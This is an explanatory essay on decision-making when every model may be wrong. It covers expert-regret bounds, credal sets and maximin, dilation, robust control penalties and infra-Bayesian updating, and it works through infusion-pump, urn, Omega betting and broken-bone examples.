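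A check on the total number harmed would reject the pump's 0.001 hypothesis after 10,000 trial patients. The designers could then allow every constant rate, and a rate of 0.003 would pass the same check. Whether another check finds the second drug depends on how the patients taking it are distributed. Suppose doctors again prescribe it to all 20 patients in 1% of wards, or five of the 500 wards. At least one ward will almost certainly have four or more harmed patients. Under a constant rate of 0.003, the chance of finding such a ward is about one in 5,000. Anyone counting harm by ward would therefore have a strong reason to ask how those wards differ.

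But if the patients on the drug are scattered at random, a constant rate of 0.00299 describes the records exactly, and no check on them can reveal the drug. No check on the low-setting patients would reveal the hospital's contaminated tubing either. Model checking therefore works only if the missing cause leaves a trace in the data, somebody chooses a check that detects it, and somebody can then think of the right way to expand the model.

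### Competing with the best expert

Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the environment. It guarantees only that a learner will do almost as well as the best member of a given set of strategies. In the standard setting, there are N experts, each a rule for predicting or deciding. In every round, the learner follows one expert and then sees what each of them would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret here is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single expert over the same rounds. If the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance, it can guarantee

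regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

The learner can achieve this by giving each expert the weight exp(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far, and following an expert drawn with probability proportional to its weight. The rate η plays the same role as in a tempered posterior.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N. At the end, it is at least the best expert's weight, exp(−ηL_best). In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times the learner's expected loss, minus η²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality for quantities confined to a fixed range. Adding up the rounds gives

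regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals the bound above. For 10,000 rounds and 100 experts, the bound is √(10,000 × 4.605 / 2), or about 152, which is about 0.015 per round.

This proof assumes nothing about how the losses arise, so the bound holds whatever structure the model leaves out. The losses may depend on a second drug, change halfway through, or be chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm and all its past choices but not the next random draw.

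The loss it guarantees may still be high. Suppose a hospital in the deployment setting can assign a nurse to watch a patient during the infusion and treat any reaction before it does harm. Assigning a nurse incurs a loss of 0.1, and an unwatched reaction incurs a loss of 1. The hospital sees whether the patient reacts in either case, so it can work out afterwards what loss every rule would have incurred. Its experts are 100 rules based on age, weight and similar facts, none of which affects the risk. Since only about 6% of patients react, the best of these rules is never to assign a nurse, with a loss of about 607 over 10,000 patients. The learner's expected loss is then at most about 759. The experts don't include a rule that assigns nurses only to patients on the second drug, which would lose about 307.

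The guarantee is also harder to obtain when the learner sees only the result of its own action, as when it chooses the pump's setting. These are called bandit problems. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that regret then grows with the square root of the number of strategies, instead of the square root of its logarithm. Going from 100 strategies to a million raises the earlier bound from 152 to 263, but it multiplies the bandit bound by about 100. With only two strategies, "always low" and "always high", the added regret is manageable. An agnostic learner in the hospital with contaminated tubing would have to try the high setting often enough to discover that it is better, so it wouldn't keep choosing the low one.

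In general reinforcement learning, where an action can change the situations that follow, Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic learning usually requires infeasible amounts of data. They propose instead using hypotheses that each describe only part of the environment.

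## Can a set of probabilities represent uncertainty that no single prior captures?

A hypothesis that describes only part of the environment is compatible with many probability distributions. A Bayesian would put weights on those distributions and average them into one. The alternative is to keep the whole set, without weights, as the state of belief.

### Unknown probabilities and Ellsberg's urn

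In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Economists now call uncertainty Knightian when there are no grounds for choosing one distribution. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, another online lecture, uses Knight's distinction to separate a dislike of known risks from a dislike of not knowing the distribution.

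Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat the two differently. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of four bets pays one dollar:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
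| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If someone maximises expected winnings, the first preference means that they consider red more probable than blue. The second means that they consider "blue or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and so blue more probable than red. No single distribution fits both preferences.

It is disputed whether this shows anything about rational belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the preferences as a habit of suspicion, because people who offer bets in real life often know something about the odds. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than the earlier literature suggested.

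### Choosing by the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. For the urn, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation of a bet is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper expectation is the largest. The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of lower and upper expectations in 1991.

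Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. The lower expectations of the four bets are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent prefers I to II and IV to III, as many people do. If the true distribution is in the set, an action's true expected value is guaranteed to be at least its lower expectation.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) explains that the set can be assumed to be closed and convex, because adding every mixture of its members, and every limit of such mixtures, doesn't change the smallest expected value of any action. She also notes that maximin has the mathematical structure of a game against an opponent who picks the distribution. The opponent is only a way to represent caution about the part of the uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

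Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences amount to following this rule. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of the world. They assume that preferences over acts are complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They add two less common assumptions:

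- **Certainty independence:** mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Standard expected utility theory requires independence for mixtures with any act, constant or not, which rules out a preference for hedging. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. An even mixture of the two bets gives a one-half chance of winning whichever color is drawn. Standard theory requires the person to be indifferent between this mixture and the original bets, but Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the person to prefer the mixture.

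They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these assumptions exactly when, for some utility function and some credal set, the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

This set represents how the person chooses, and the theorem does not require it to contain the true distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest a different reading, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. The theorem then supports the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which minimises the largest expected loss, but this reading requires someone to know which distributions are possible.

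### Why a mixture is not the set

If a Bayesian represents ignorance about an urn by spreading weight over its possible contents, those weights average out to one probability for a single draw. Kosoy uses an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, with one bet that pays $100 on red and another that pays $100 on black. Under any prior, the values of the two bets add up to $100, so they can't both be worth less than $50. If the credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet is worth $40 under maximin.

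A reasoner with this set can also gain by randomising. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. A Bayesian never does better by randomising than by taking the best single option.

For the pump, equal weights on harm rates of 0.001 and 0.01 give an expected 5.5 harmed patients in a thousand. The credal set of all rates from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a range of 1 to 10 expected harmed patients in a thousand. The equal mixture is one member of that set, and we have no reason to prefer it to the others.

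Some Bayesians think they can accommodate this kind of ignorance. *Towards a Bayesian theory of second-order uncertainty* (2014) proposes extending the standard norms to cover it instead of rejecting them.

### How large a set the pump needs

With a credal set from 0.001 to 0.01, the upper expectation is 10 harmed patients in a thousand, which is the bound the pump's designers had already proved. Dropping the weights removes an arbitrary choice but adds no possibilities, so the deployment rate of 0.0607 is still outside the set.

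The designers could enlarge the set by ε-contamination, a device from robust statistics. If P is the distribution of outcomes in the trial, the set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where Q can be any distribution over the same outcomes. The number ε is the share of probability that the designers leave unspecified. With a trial rate of 0.00299, the highest harm rate in the set is (1 − ε) × 0.00299 + ε:

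| ε | Most patients harmed per 1,000, in expectation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 53 |
| 0.058 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 202 |

The set includes the deployment rate only if ε is at least about 0.058. The trial gives no reason to choose 0.058 over 0.01, so the designers would have to guess how much a cause they haven't thought of could raise the harm rate. They faced the same problem with the catch-all hypothesis, because giving it a weight of 0.1 produces a contamination set with ε equal to 0.1 and P equal to the even mixture of their two rates.

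The right ε also depends on which variables the model includes, even when the patients are the same, because a more detailed model can be wrong in more ways. If the trial had recorded who takes the second drug, P would assign a probability of 0.99 to a patient not taking it. That share falls to 0.70 in deployment, so the set would need an ε of at least 0.29 to include the new distribution.

### The price of caution

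A larger set can make maximin too cautious. Suppose the high setting saves a day and harming a patient counts as 50 lost days, as in the hospital with contaminated tubing, but the low setting now harms nobody. Maximin then chooses the high setting only if the highest harm rate in the set is below 0.02. With the set from 0.001 to 0.01, the hospital uses the high setting but loses about two days per patient in deployment.

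With a contamination set and any ε above about 0.017, maximin chooses the low setting, which is the right choice in deployment. But if the patients had stayed like those in the trial, the hospital would have given up an average of 0.85 days per patient with no gain in safety.

This calculation assumes that the designers doubt their model only at the high setting. If they apply the same ε to the low setting, its worst harm rate rises from 0 to ε. The worst rate at the high setting is never more than 0.003 above that, a loss of at most 0.15 days, which is less than the day that setting saves. The high setting is therefore the maximin choice for every ε. With ε at 0.058, the set contains the true harm rate at both settings and the upper bound on harm is correct, yet the hospital makes the wrong choice. Maximin guarantees a lower bound on the expected value of the chosen action, but another action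 may do much better.

### When evidence widens the set

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its members. Sometimes this widens the range of probabilities for an event no matter what the evidence turns out to be, an effect philosophers call dilation.

The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin. A friend picks a statement that the reasoner knows nothing about. If the statement is true, the friend writes it on the heads side and its negation on the tails side. If it is false, the friend does the reverse. The friend then paints over the marks that distinguish heads from tails and tosses the coin, which lands with the statement showing. Before the toss, the probability of heads was one half. Now it could be anything from 0 to 1, because the coin has landed heads exactly when the statement is true. The same range would apply if the negation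 were showing.

White objects that the reasoner knew beforehand that either result would lead to this range, and so should have held it from the start. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, reply that dilation can occur only if the evidence does not rule out dependence between the two events. There is no dilation if the reasoner knows that the events are independent, meaning that the probability of both occurring is the product of their separate probabilities. In White's example, the face showing is independent of heads only if the statement has a probability of exactly one half.

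Dilation seems less strange in a medical trial. Suppose a fair coin assigns each patient to the high or the low setting, and the harm rate at each could be anything from 0.001 to 0.01. Before anyone sees the outcome, the probability that a patient is on the high setting is 0.5. If the patient is harmed, that probability is between 0.09 and 0.91, and if not, it is between 0.498 and 0.502. Either outcome widens the range. This is reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about the setting but the designers don't know which setting is more dangerous.

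Seidenfeld and Wasserman investigated when dilation occurs, and which sets around a uniform distribution are immune to it, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). They point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

White's coin is an example of this conflict. Suppose a bet on heads costs $4 and pays $10. Before the toss, every distribution in the set gives the bet an expected profit of $1. After a maximin reasoner sees the coin, the lowest expected profit in the set is a loss of $4, so the reasoner rejects the bet. The reasoner would therefore pay up to $1 not to look. Before the toss, the reasoner prefers the plan of buying the bet whichever side shows to refusing it, but abandons that plan after seeing either side.

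The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which sometimes means ignoring evidence that Bayes' rule would use. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider changing the update rule and restricting which credal sets are reasonable. Infra-Bayesianism also changes the update rule, so that plans made beforehand remain optimal.

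Even without new evidence, a reasoner using maximin can reject bets one at a time that they would accept as a pair. Adam Elga, another philosopher, imagines someone who hears of two bets, one after the other, on a coin whose bias could be anything. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone using maximin would reject each bet on its own. A reasoner who knows that both are coming can avoid this by choosing a plan for the pair. Elga claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could rule out refusing both bets, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted in an erratum that one can.

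### Sets that never learn

A set can also be so wide that evidence has no effect on it. Suppose the designers regard every weight x from 0 to 1 on the 0.001 rate as permissible, with the remaining weight on 0.01. The trial result of three harmed patients in 1,000 favours 0.001 by about 8.3 to one, so the posterior weight is

8.3x / (8.3x + 1 − x)

This expression goes from 0 to 1 as x does, so the updated set is as wide as the original. No amount of further data would narrow it. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

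Walley accepted that a completely vacuous set stays vacuous, and recommended near-vacuous sets instead. If the designers restrict x to between 0.1 and 0.9, the trial result changes the range to 0.48 to 0.99. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets. Another proposal is to discard any prior that made the evidence extremely improbable.

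These repairs require some reason for leaving priors out. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that this requirement undermines a common motive for using credal sets. The philosopher James Joyce recommends including every probability function compatible with the evidence, because adopting a precise probability usually means claiming more than the evidence supports. But almost every function qualifies before any evidence arrives, which makes the initial set so wide that inertia affects almost all later beliefs. To avoid this, the reasoner has to choose a narrower set largely on subjective grounds, as Bayesians do when they choose a prior.

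Learning doesn't help if all the hypotheses are wrong, because a set of priors converges on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, just as a single prior does. If the designers start with weights between 0.1 and 0.9, then after a typical trial of 10,000 patients, even the prior that initially gave 0.01 the most weight ends up giving 0.001 about 200 million times as much weight as 0.01.

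### Penalising distance from the model

A credal set treats all its members alike and ignores every distribution outside it. Robust control can instead consider all distributions and penalise those far from an approximating model. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this approach from engineering into economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies a decision maker who fears that the data come from a perturbed version of the approximating model. It measures the perturbation by relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and relates several versions of the problem to one another and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule.

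In the version with a penalty, the value of an action under a model q is

min over all p of [expected utility under p + λD(p‖q)]

A distribution p under which the action does badly lowers the first term, but the penalty grows as p moves away from q. When λ is small, even distant distributions carry only a small penalty, so the decision maker is cautious. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches ordinary expected utility under q.

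For the pump, let q be the trial distribution and measure utility in days saved. The low setting, modelled as harmless, has a value of zero. The high setting's value depends on λ:

| λ | Harm rate that gives the minimum | Value of the high setting, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.31 | −2.65 |

The designers should switch to the low setting if λ is below about 16. Lowering λ from 20 to 10 raises the harm rate they guard against from 3.5% to 31%, so the result is sensitive to λ, which the trial doesn't supply.

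Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend this approach to a list of models, Q, none of which need be correct. Their criterion gives an action the value

min over all p of [expected utility under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q)]

where c is a measure of distance. The listed models are ones that somebody has substantive reasons to propose, and the penalty on each is zero. Any other distribution carries a penalty that depends on how far it is from the nearest listed model. If Q has one member and c is λ times the relative entropy, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule. If the penalty on everything outside Q is infinite, it is maximin over the list. A person who uses maximin in that way may know that all the models are wrong, but doesn't let it affect the decision.

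Suppose Q contains all harm rates from 0.001 to 0.01. Maximin over Q values the high setting at 0.5 days. With a relative-entropy penalty for leaving Q, weighted by λ = 50, the value falls to 0.15 days, and the minimum occurs at a harm rate of 0.027, well outside Q.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from assumptions about two rankings of actions. The first ranks one action above another only if it does at least as well under every listed model, after allowing for errors in that model. This leaves many pairs unranked. Because people still have to choose, the second ranks every pair, applying a cautious rule where the first gives no ranking.

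### Events the model calls impossible

A relative-entropy neighbourhood of q, of any finite radius, excludes every distribution p that gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under q, because D(p‖q) is then infinite.

The pump calculation above depended on this. The designers modelled the low setting as harmless, so its value stayed at zero for every λ. If contaminated tubing harms 1% of patients at that setting, the calculation would leave out that harm however much the designers feared misspecification. The criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues can avoid this. They call statistical distances with such infinite penalties "divergences", but their criterion also allows distances that give these distributions a finite penalty.

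The Wasserstein distance is one such measure. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into another. It stays finite even if some of the probability moves to an outcome to which the model gave zero probability. It also depends on how different the outcomes are. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to a five-day stay for every patient, but 1% stay longer. If those patients stay one extra day, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 days, and if they stay 50 extra days, it is 0.5 days. The relative entropy is infinite in both cases.

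If the distance between harm and no harm is 1, the Wasserstein distance between two pump distributions is just the difference in their harm rates. The three kinds of neighbourhood then need these sizes to include the true rates:

| | High setting: model 0.00299, truth 0.0607 | Low setting: model 0, truth 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | 0.058 | 0.01 |
| Relative entropy | 0.127 | No size is enough |
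| Wasserstein distance | 0.058 | 0.01 |

Wasserstein neighbourhoods can cover events to which the model gives probability zero, but someone still has to choose the radius and the distances between outcomes. If the radius is the same for both settings, maximin wrongly chooses the high setting in deployment, as it does with equal contamination. The distances are also defined only between listed outcomes, so no radius covers a harm in a variable that the model lacks.

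## How does infra-Bayesianism work?

A credal set can represent ignorance that no single prior captures, but the usual update rule can make an agent reverse a sensible plan, and an agent with a very wide set may never learn. Infra-Bayesianism keeps credal sets and the maximin rule but changes the update rule. It also treats each set as one hypothesis among many and puts an ordinary prior over those hypotheses.

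Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 in a series of online posts, which Appel signed as Diffractor. Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled in the proofs. They now call the posts' notation obsolete and refer beginners to a later series by Gelb.

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism to address a gap in learning theory. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that when all of a learner's hypotheses are false, there are classical results for learners that only predict, but few for reinforcement learning, where the learner also acts. Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result they found was Shalizi's, which requires the data to have stable long-run averages. Kosoy said on AXRP that this is a strong assumption, because physical systems settle down when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, but everything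 interesting in the real world happens before then.

Sets of probabilities were not new, and Kosoy describes the main novelty as connecting them to the theory of reinforcement learning.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Suppose the world produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Every bit in an even position is zero, and the bits in odd positions follow no pattern the reasoner can compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit, including those in odd positions, and so does any weighted average of such hypotheses.

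In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a partial model, which constrains the environment without fully specifying it. For example, the partial model "all even bits are zero" is the set of all probability distributions in which every even bit is zero with probability one. The set doesn't restrict the odd bits, so it includes distributions that are too complex for any computer. The reasoner doesn't have to list the distributions, because it only uses the simple property they share. The partial model can therefore be true of an environment that it doesn't fully describe.

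Diffractor and Vanessa therefore assume only that the environment has some easily computed properties that an agent can exploit, not that the whole environment is easy to compute. They build on an earlier paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, which covers pure prediction. Given a countable list of such properties, it constructs a forecaster whose predictions eventually conform to every property on the list that the environment has.

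An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over partial models, just as a Bayesian has a prior over complete ones. To evaluate an action, it finds the action's lowest expected value within each partial model and averages the results using the prior weights:

value = w1 × (lowest expected value in set 1) + w2 × (lowest expected value in set 2) + …

Suppose the agent gives a weight of one half to "all even bits are zero" and one half to "anything can happen". A ticket costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the agent guesses the next bit correctly.

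| Guess | Worst case if even bits are zero | Worst case if anything can happen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even bit is 0 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.10 |
| An even bit is 1 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| An odd bit is 0 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| An odd bit is 1 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |

The agent buys tickets on even bits but not on odd ones. A Bayesian would also buy tickets on the odd bits, because one of the two guesses must have a probability of at least one half, which makes a ticket on that guess worth at least $0.10. If somebody who can foresee the guesses sets the odd bits, the Bayesian could lose every time.

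Partial models can also be combined by intersecting their sets of distributions. The intersection of "all even bits are zero" and "all odd bits are one" contains only one distribution, which is certain to produce the sequence that alternates between one and zero. If two partial models contradict each other, their intersection is empty. Intersection works like "and" in logic, and Kosoy thinks of infra-Bayesianism as a synthesis of probability theory and logic.

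### Partial models for an agent that acts

When the agent acts, a partial model has to cover the consequences of the agent's actions. One could represent the model as a set of environments, each of which gives a probability to every outcome of every action, but Diffractor and Vanessa point out that some differences between such sets don't matter. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two outcomes, also 0 and 1. In one environment the outcome is always 0, and in another it is always 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome always matches the action, changes nothing, because whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the first two.

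In this theory, a partial model therefore gives each policy (a complete plan of what to do in every situation) a set of allowed probability distributions over everything that could happen. The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

For the infusion pump, one partial model is that nobody is harmed at the low setting, while at the high setting each patient's chance of harm is between 0.001 and 0.2. This model is true in both the trial and deployment, because the range covers patients with and without the second drug. It has no variable for that drug, so a designer could write it down without knowing the drug exists. But the designer would have to allow for a harm rate as high as 0.2, which is twenty times the worst rate they originally considered.

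### Omega's questions

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb uses a betting game to show what can go wrong when a Bayesian faces something too complex to model. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability one half, independently of the other. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask. Its opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet earns $1.10, and an incorrect one loses $1.

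Bob, a Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. He assumes that his bets don't affect the real answer. Whichever question he hears, either yes or no must then have a probability of at least one half, so he always bets, expecting to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05.

But Bob has only a one in four chance of being right about both questions. Omega can predict his bets, so in the other three cases out of four, it asks a question that he will get wrong. His expected result in each round is

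0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Here the loss becomes practically certain over many rounds.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the answers but doesn't assign probabilities to Omega's choice. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, however Omega's choice depends on them. In one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Under that distribution, she would also expect to lose $0.475 per round if she bet on yes for both questions. Betting on only one of the questions is no safer, because Omega might ask that question only when she would get it wrong, for an expected loss of $0.50. Refusing to bet is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

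Tossing a coin to choose between yes and no would help if Omega couldn't predict the toss. Ingrid would then be right half the time whichever question she heard, and could expect to gain $0.05. Diffractor and Vanessa rule this out by considering only policies without randomness. They treat any coin or random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or predictable.

Bob could also avoid the loss by dropping his assumption that his bets don't affect the answers. If he thought that betting on yes made the answer more likely to be no, and betting on no made it more likely to be yes, he would refuse to bet. Gelb objects that this would give him an odd picture of how the world works. Bob's bets don't change the answers, but are connected to his losses only because Omega predicts them, and a correct hypothesis would have to include Omega's model of Bob. So the example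 doesn't prove that every Bayesian must lose to Omega. A Bayesian who gave some weight to "my bets are usually wrong" could learn to stop betting after enough losses. But he would need that hypothesis in his class from the start, whereas Ingrid only needs to leave Omega's choice open.

Kosoy applies the same approach to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to fill a box with money based on what it expects the agent to choose.

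### A scale and an offset

Ingrid chose her policy before the game began. An agent that learns as it goes also needs an update rule, and applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in a credal set can make the agent abandon a good plan. Kosoy and Appel solve this by keeping two more numbers with each distribution.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the definitions for problems with finitely many outcomes. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale of zero or more, and b is an offset of zero or more. If f is the value of each possible course of events, the a-measure gives it the value

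λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value any of them gives. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. The full theory requires these sets to be closed and convex, among other conditions, and uses measures with negative parts in intermediate steps.

When the agent observes an event A, it updates each a-measure in two steps. It first removes every outcome in which A didn't happen, which reduces the scale from λ to λ times the probability of A under μ. It then adds to the offset what its plan would have earned, in expectation, if A had not happened.

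### A plan that survives the evidence

Suppose a patient has a broken bone. If it heals by itself, the result is worth 1. If it doesn't, which we can call event A, the doctor can either operate or fit a brace. The operation is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the brace is worth a certain 0.4. The doctor has two distributions, μ1 and μ2, and no grounds for choosing between them. (The credal set also contains their mixtures, but the lowest values always occur at μ1 or μ2.)

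| | Probability of A | Chance of success, given A | Value of planning to operate | Value of planning to use the brace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 |
| μ2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70 |
| Lowest | | | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Before anyone knows whether the bone will heal, the maximin plan is to operate if it doesn't.

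Now suppose the bone doesn't heal. If the doctor applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the operation has a 0.5 chance of success under μ1 and 0.3 under μ2. Its lowest expected value is 0.3, which is less than the brace's 0.4. The doctor therefore fits the brace, abandoning the plan to operate if the bone didn't heal.

The infra-Bayesian update gives μ1 a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1, and gives μ2 a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5. Operating is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 under μ1 and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 under μ2. The brace is worth 0.46 under μ1 and 0.70 under μ2. The lowest value is 0.55 for operating and 0.46 for the brace, so the doctor operates as planned.

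These numbers match those in the table. The match holds in general because, after the update, each a-measure gives an action the value that its original distribution gave to the whole plan containing that action. The comparison between actions can't change, so the plan remains optimal.

The last step is to rescale the values so that earning 0 for certain is worth 0 and earning 1 for certain is worth 1. In the example, earning 0 after event A would be worth 0.1, the smaller of the two offsets, and earning 1 would be worth 1. Subtracting 0.1 from every value and dividing by 0.9 makes the operation worth 0.5 and the brace 0.4. These are the two actions' values under μ1 alone, whereas conditioning each distribution separately had made the choice depend on μ2.

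This is because the patient's prospects are worse under μ1, where the bone will probably not heal by itself and the operation is the better choice. Under μ2, the bone has an even chance of healing by itself, so the patient's prospects are fairly good whatever the doctor plans.

The doctor needs both the scales and the offsets. With the scales alone, the operation would be worth 0.45 under μ1 and 0.15 under μ2, and the brace 0.36 and 0.20. The worst case would be 0.15 for the operation and 0.20 for the brace, so the doctor would again choose the brace. μ2 made the observation less probable, so its scale is low and every value under it is small. Without the offset, this would give μ2 more influence on the worst case.

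### Updates that depend on what is at stake

In Bayesian updating, a reasoner's beliefs after seeing the evidence don't depend on what the reasoner wants. Kosoy said on AXRP that the infra-Bayesian update depends on what the agent wants and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. Suppose healing by itself were worth 0 instead of 1, perhaps because another doctor is responsible for patients whose bones heal. Both offsets would then be zero, and the brace would be the better choice both before and after the bone fails to heal. The operation is the better plan only if healing by itself is worth more than 0.525. Two doctors with the same credal set and evidence can therefore reach opposite decisions if they value that outcome differently.

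A doctor might object that the bone has not healed, so it no longer matters what would have happened if it had. One reply is that a learning guarantee covers the agent's results from the start, over everything that might have happened, and an agent that keeps changing its plan halfway through can lose that guarantee. Another is that someone writing instructions for many doctors would want them to follow the plan that is best overall. But if the doctor cares only about this patient from now on, and thinks μ2 might be true, neither reply gives a reason to operate. The case for the update depends on judging whole plans, which is how Kosoy and Appel set up the problem.

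With only one a-measure, the offset adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it can't change which action is best, and rescaling removes it. Aryal and colleagues note that the infra-Bayesian update then reduces to Bayes' rule.

The agent also updates its weights on partial models after each observation. It multiplies each weight by the difference between two values under that partial model, one where what follows the observation is worth 1 and one where it is worth 0. For a single distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation. For the doctor's set, it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when healing is worth 1, and 0.5 when healing is worth 0. If an observation is impossible under every distribution in a set, the difference is zero and the agent drops that partial model. For example, the agent drops "all even bits are zero" after seeing a single 1 in an even position.

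### When every action leads to disaster

A common worry about maximin is that some terrible outcome is always possible. A commenter on *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* imagined an agent choosing between slot machines while a meteor might crash through the ceiling and kill it. If the worst case is death whatever the agent does, maximin seems to give it no reason to prefer one machine to another.

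The reply was that such a hypothesis has no effect when it has an ordinary prior weight. Suppose "the machines work normally" has a weight of 0.95, and "anything could happen, including a meteor" has a weight of 0.05. If one machine is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4 when nothing goes wrong, their overall values are

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57 and 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.38

The meteor reduces both values but doesn't change which is higher. A meteor that made everything wonderful forever wouldn't change it either. So the agent can ignore any hypothesis in which its choices make no difference.

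But some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, might still be worth something if a meteor were coming. Suppose saying goodbye is worth 0.1 if the meteor comes and 0.2 otherwise. With the weights above, its value is 0.195, so the agent still plays the better machine. If the agent instead puts both possibilities into one set without weights, the lowest value is 0 for the machine and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so the agent says goodbye, as conceded in the reply. The defence therefore works only if the agent can give the disaster a small probability instead of treating it as Knightian uncertainty.

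The pump poses a harder version of this problem, because a disaster may affect only one of the actions. Suppose the designers give weight w to a partial model in which nobody is harmed at the low setting but anything can happen at the high one, and give the remaining weight to the trial distribution. At the high setting, this mixture is a contamination set with ε equal to w, so maximin again chooses the low setting once w is above about 0.017. The partial model doesn't drop out of the comparison, because its worst case is much worse at the high setting than at the low one.

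### Whether it is only risk aversion

An infradistribution can be described equivalently without sets, as a rule that gives a value to every bet. Kosoy said on AXRP that she finds this version more elegant. If the rule comes from a single probability distribution, an even mixture of two bets is worth the average of their values. For an infradistribution, the mixture can be worth more than the average but never less, as with the coin toss between the two bets on Kosoy's urn. Kosoy said this property, called concavity, can be understood intuitively as a way of making risk-averse decisions.

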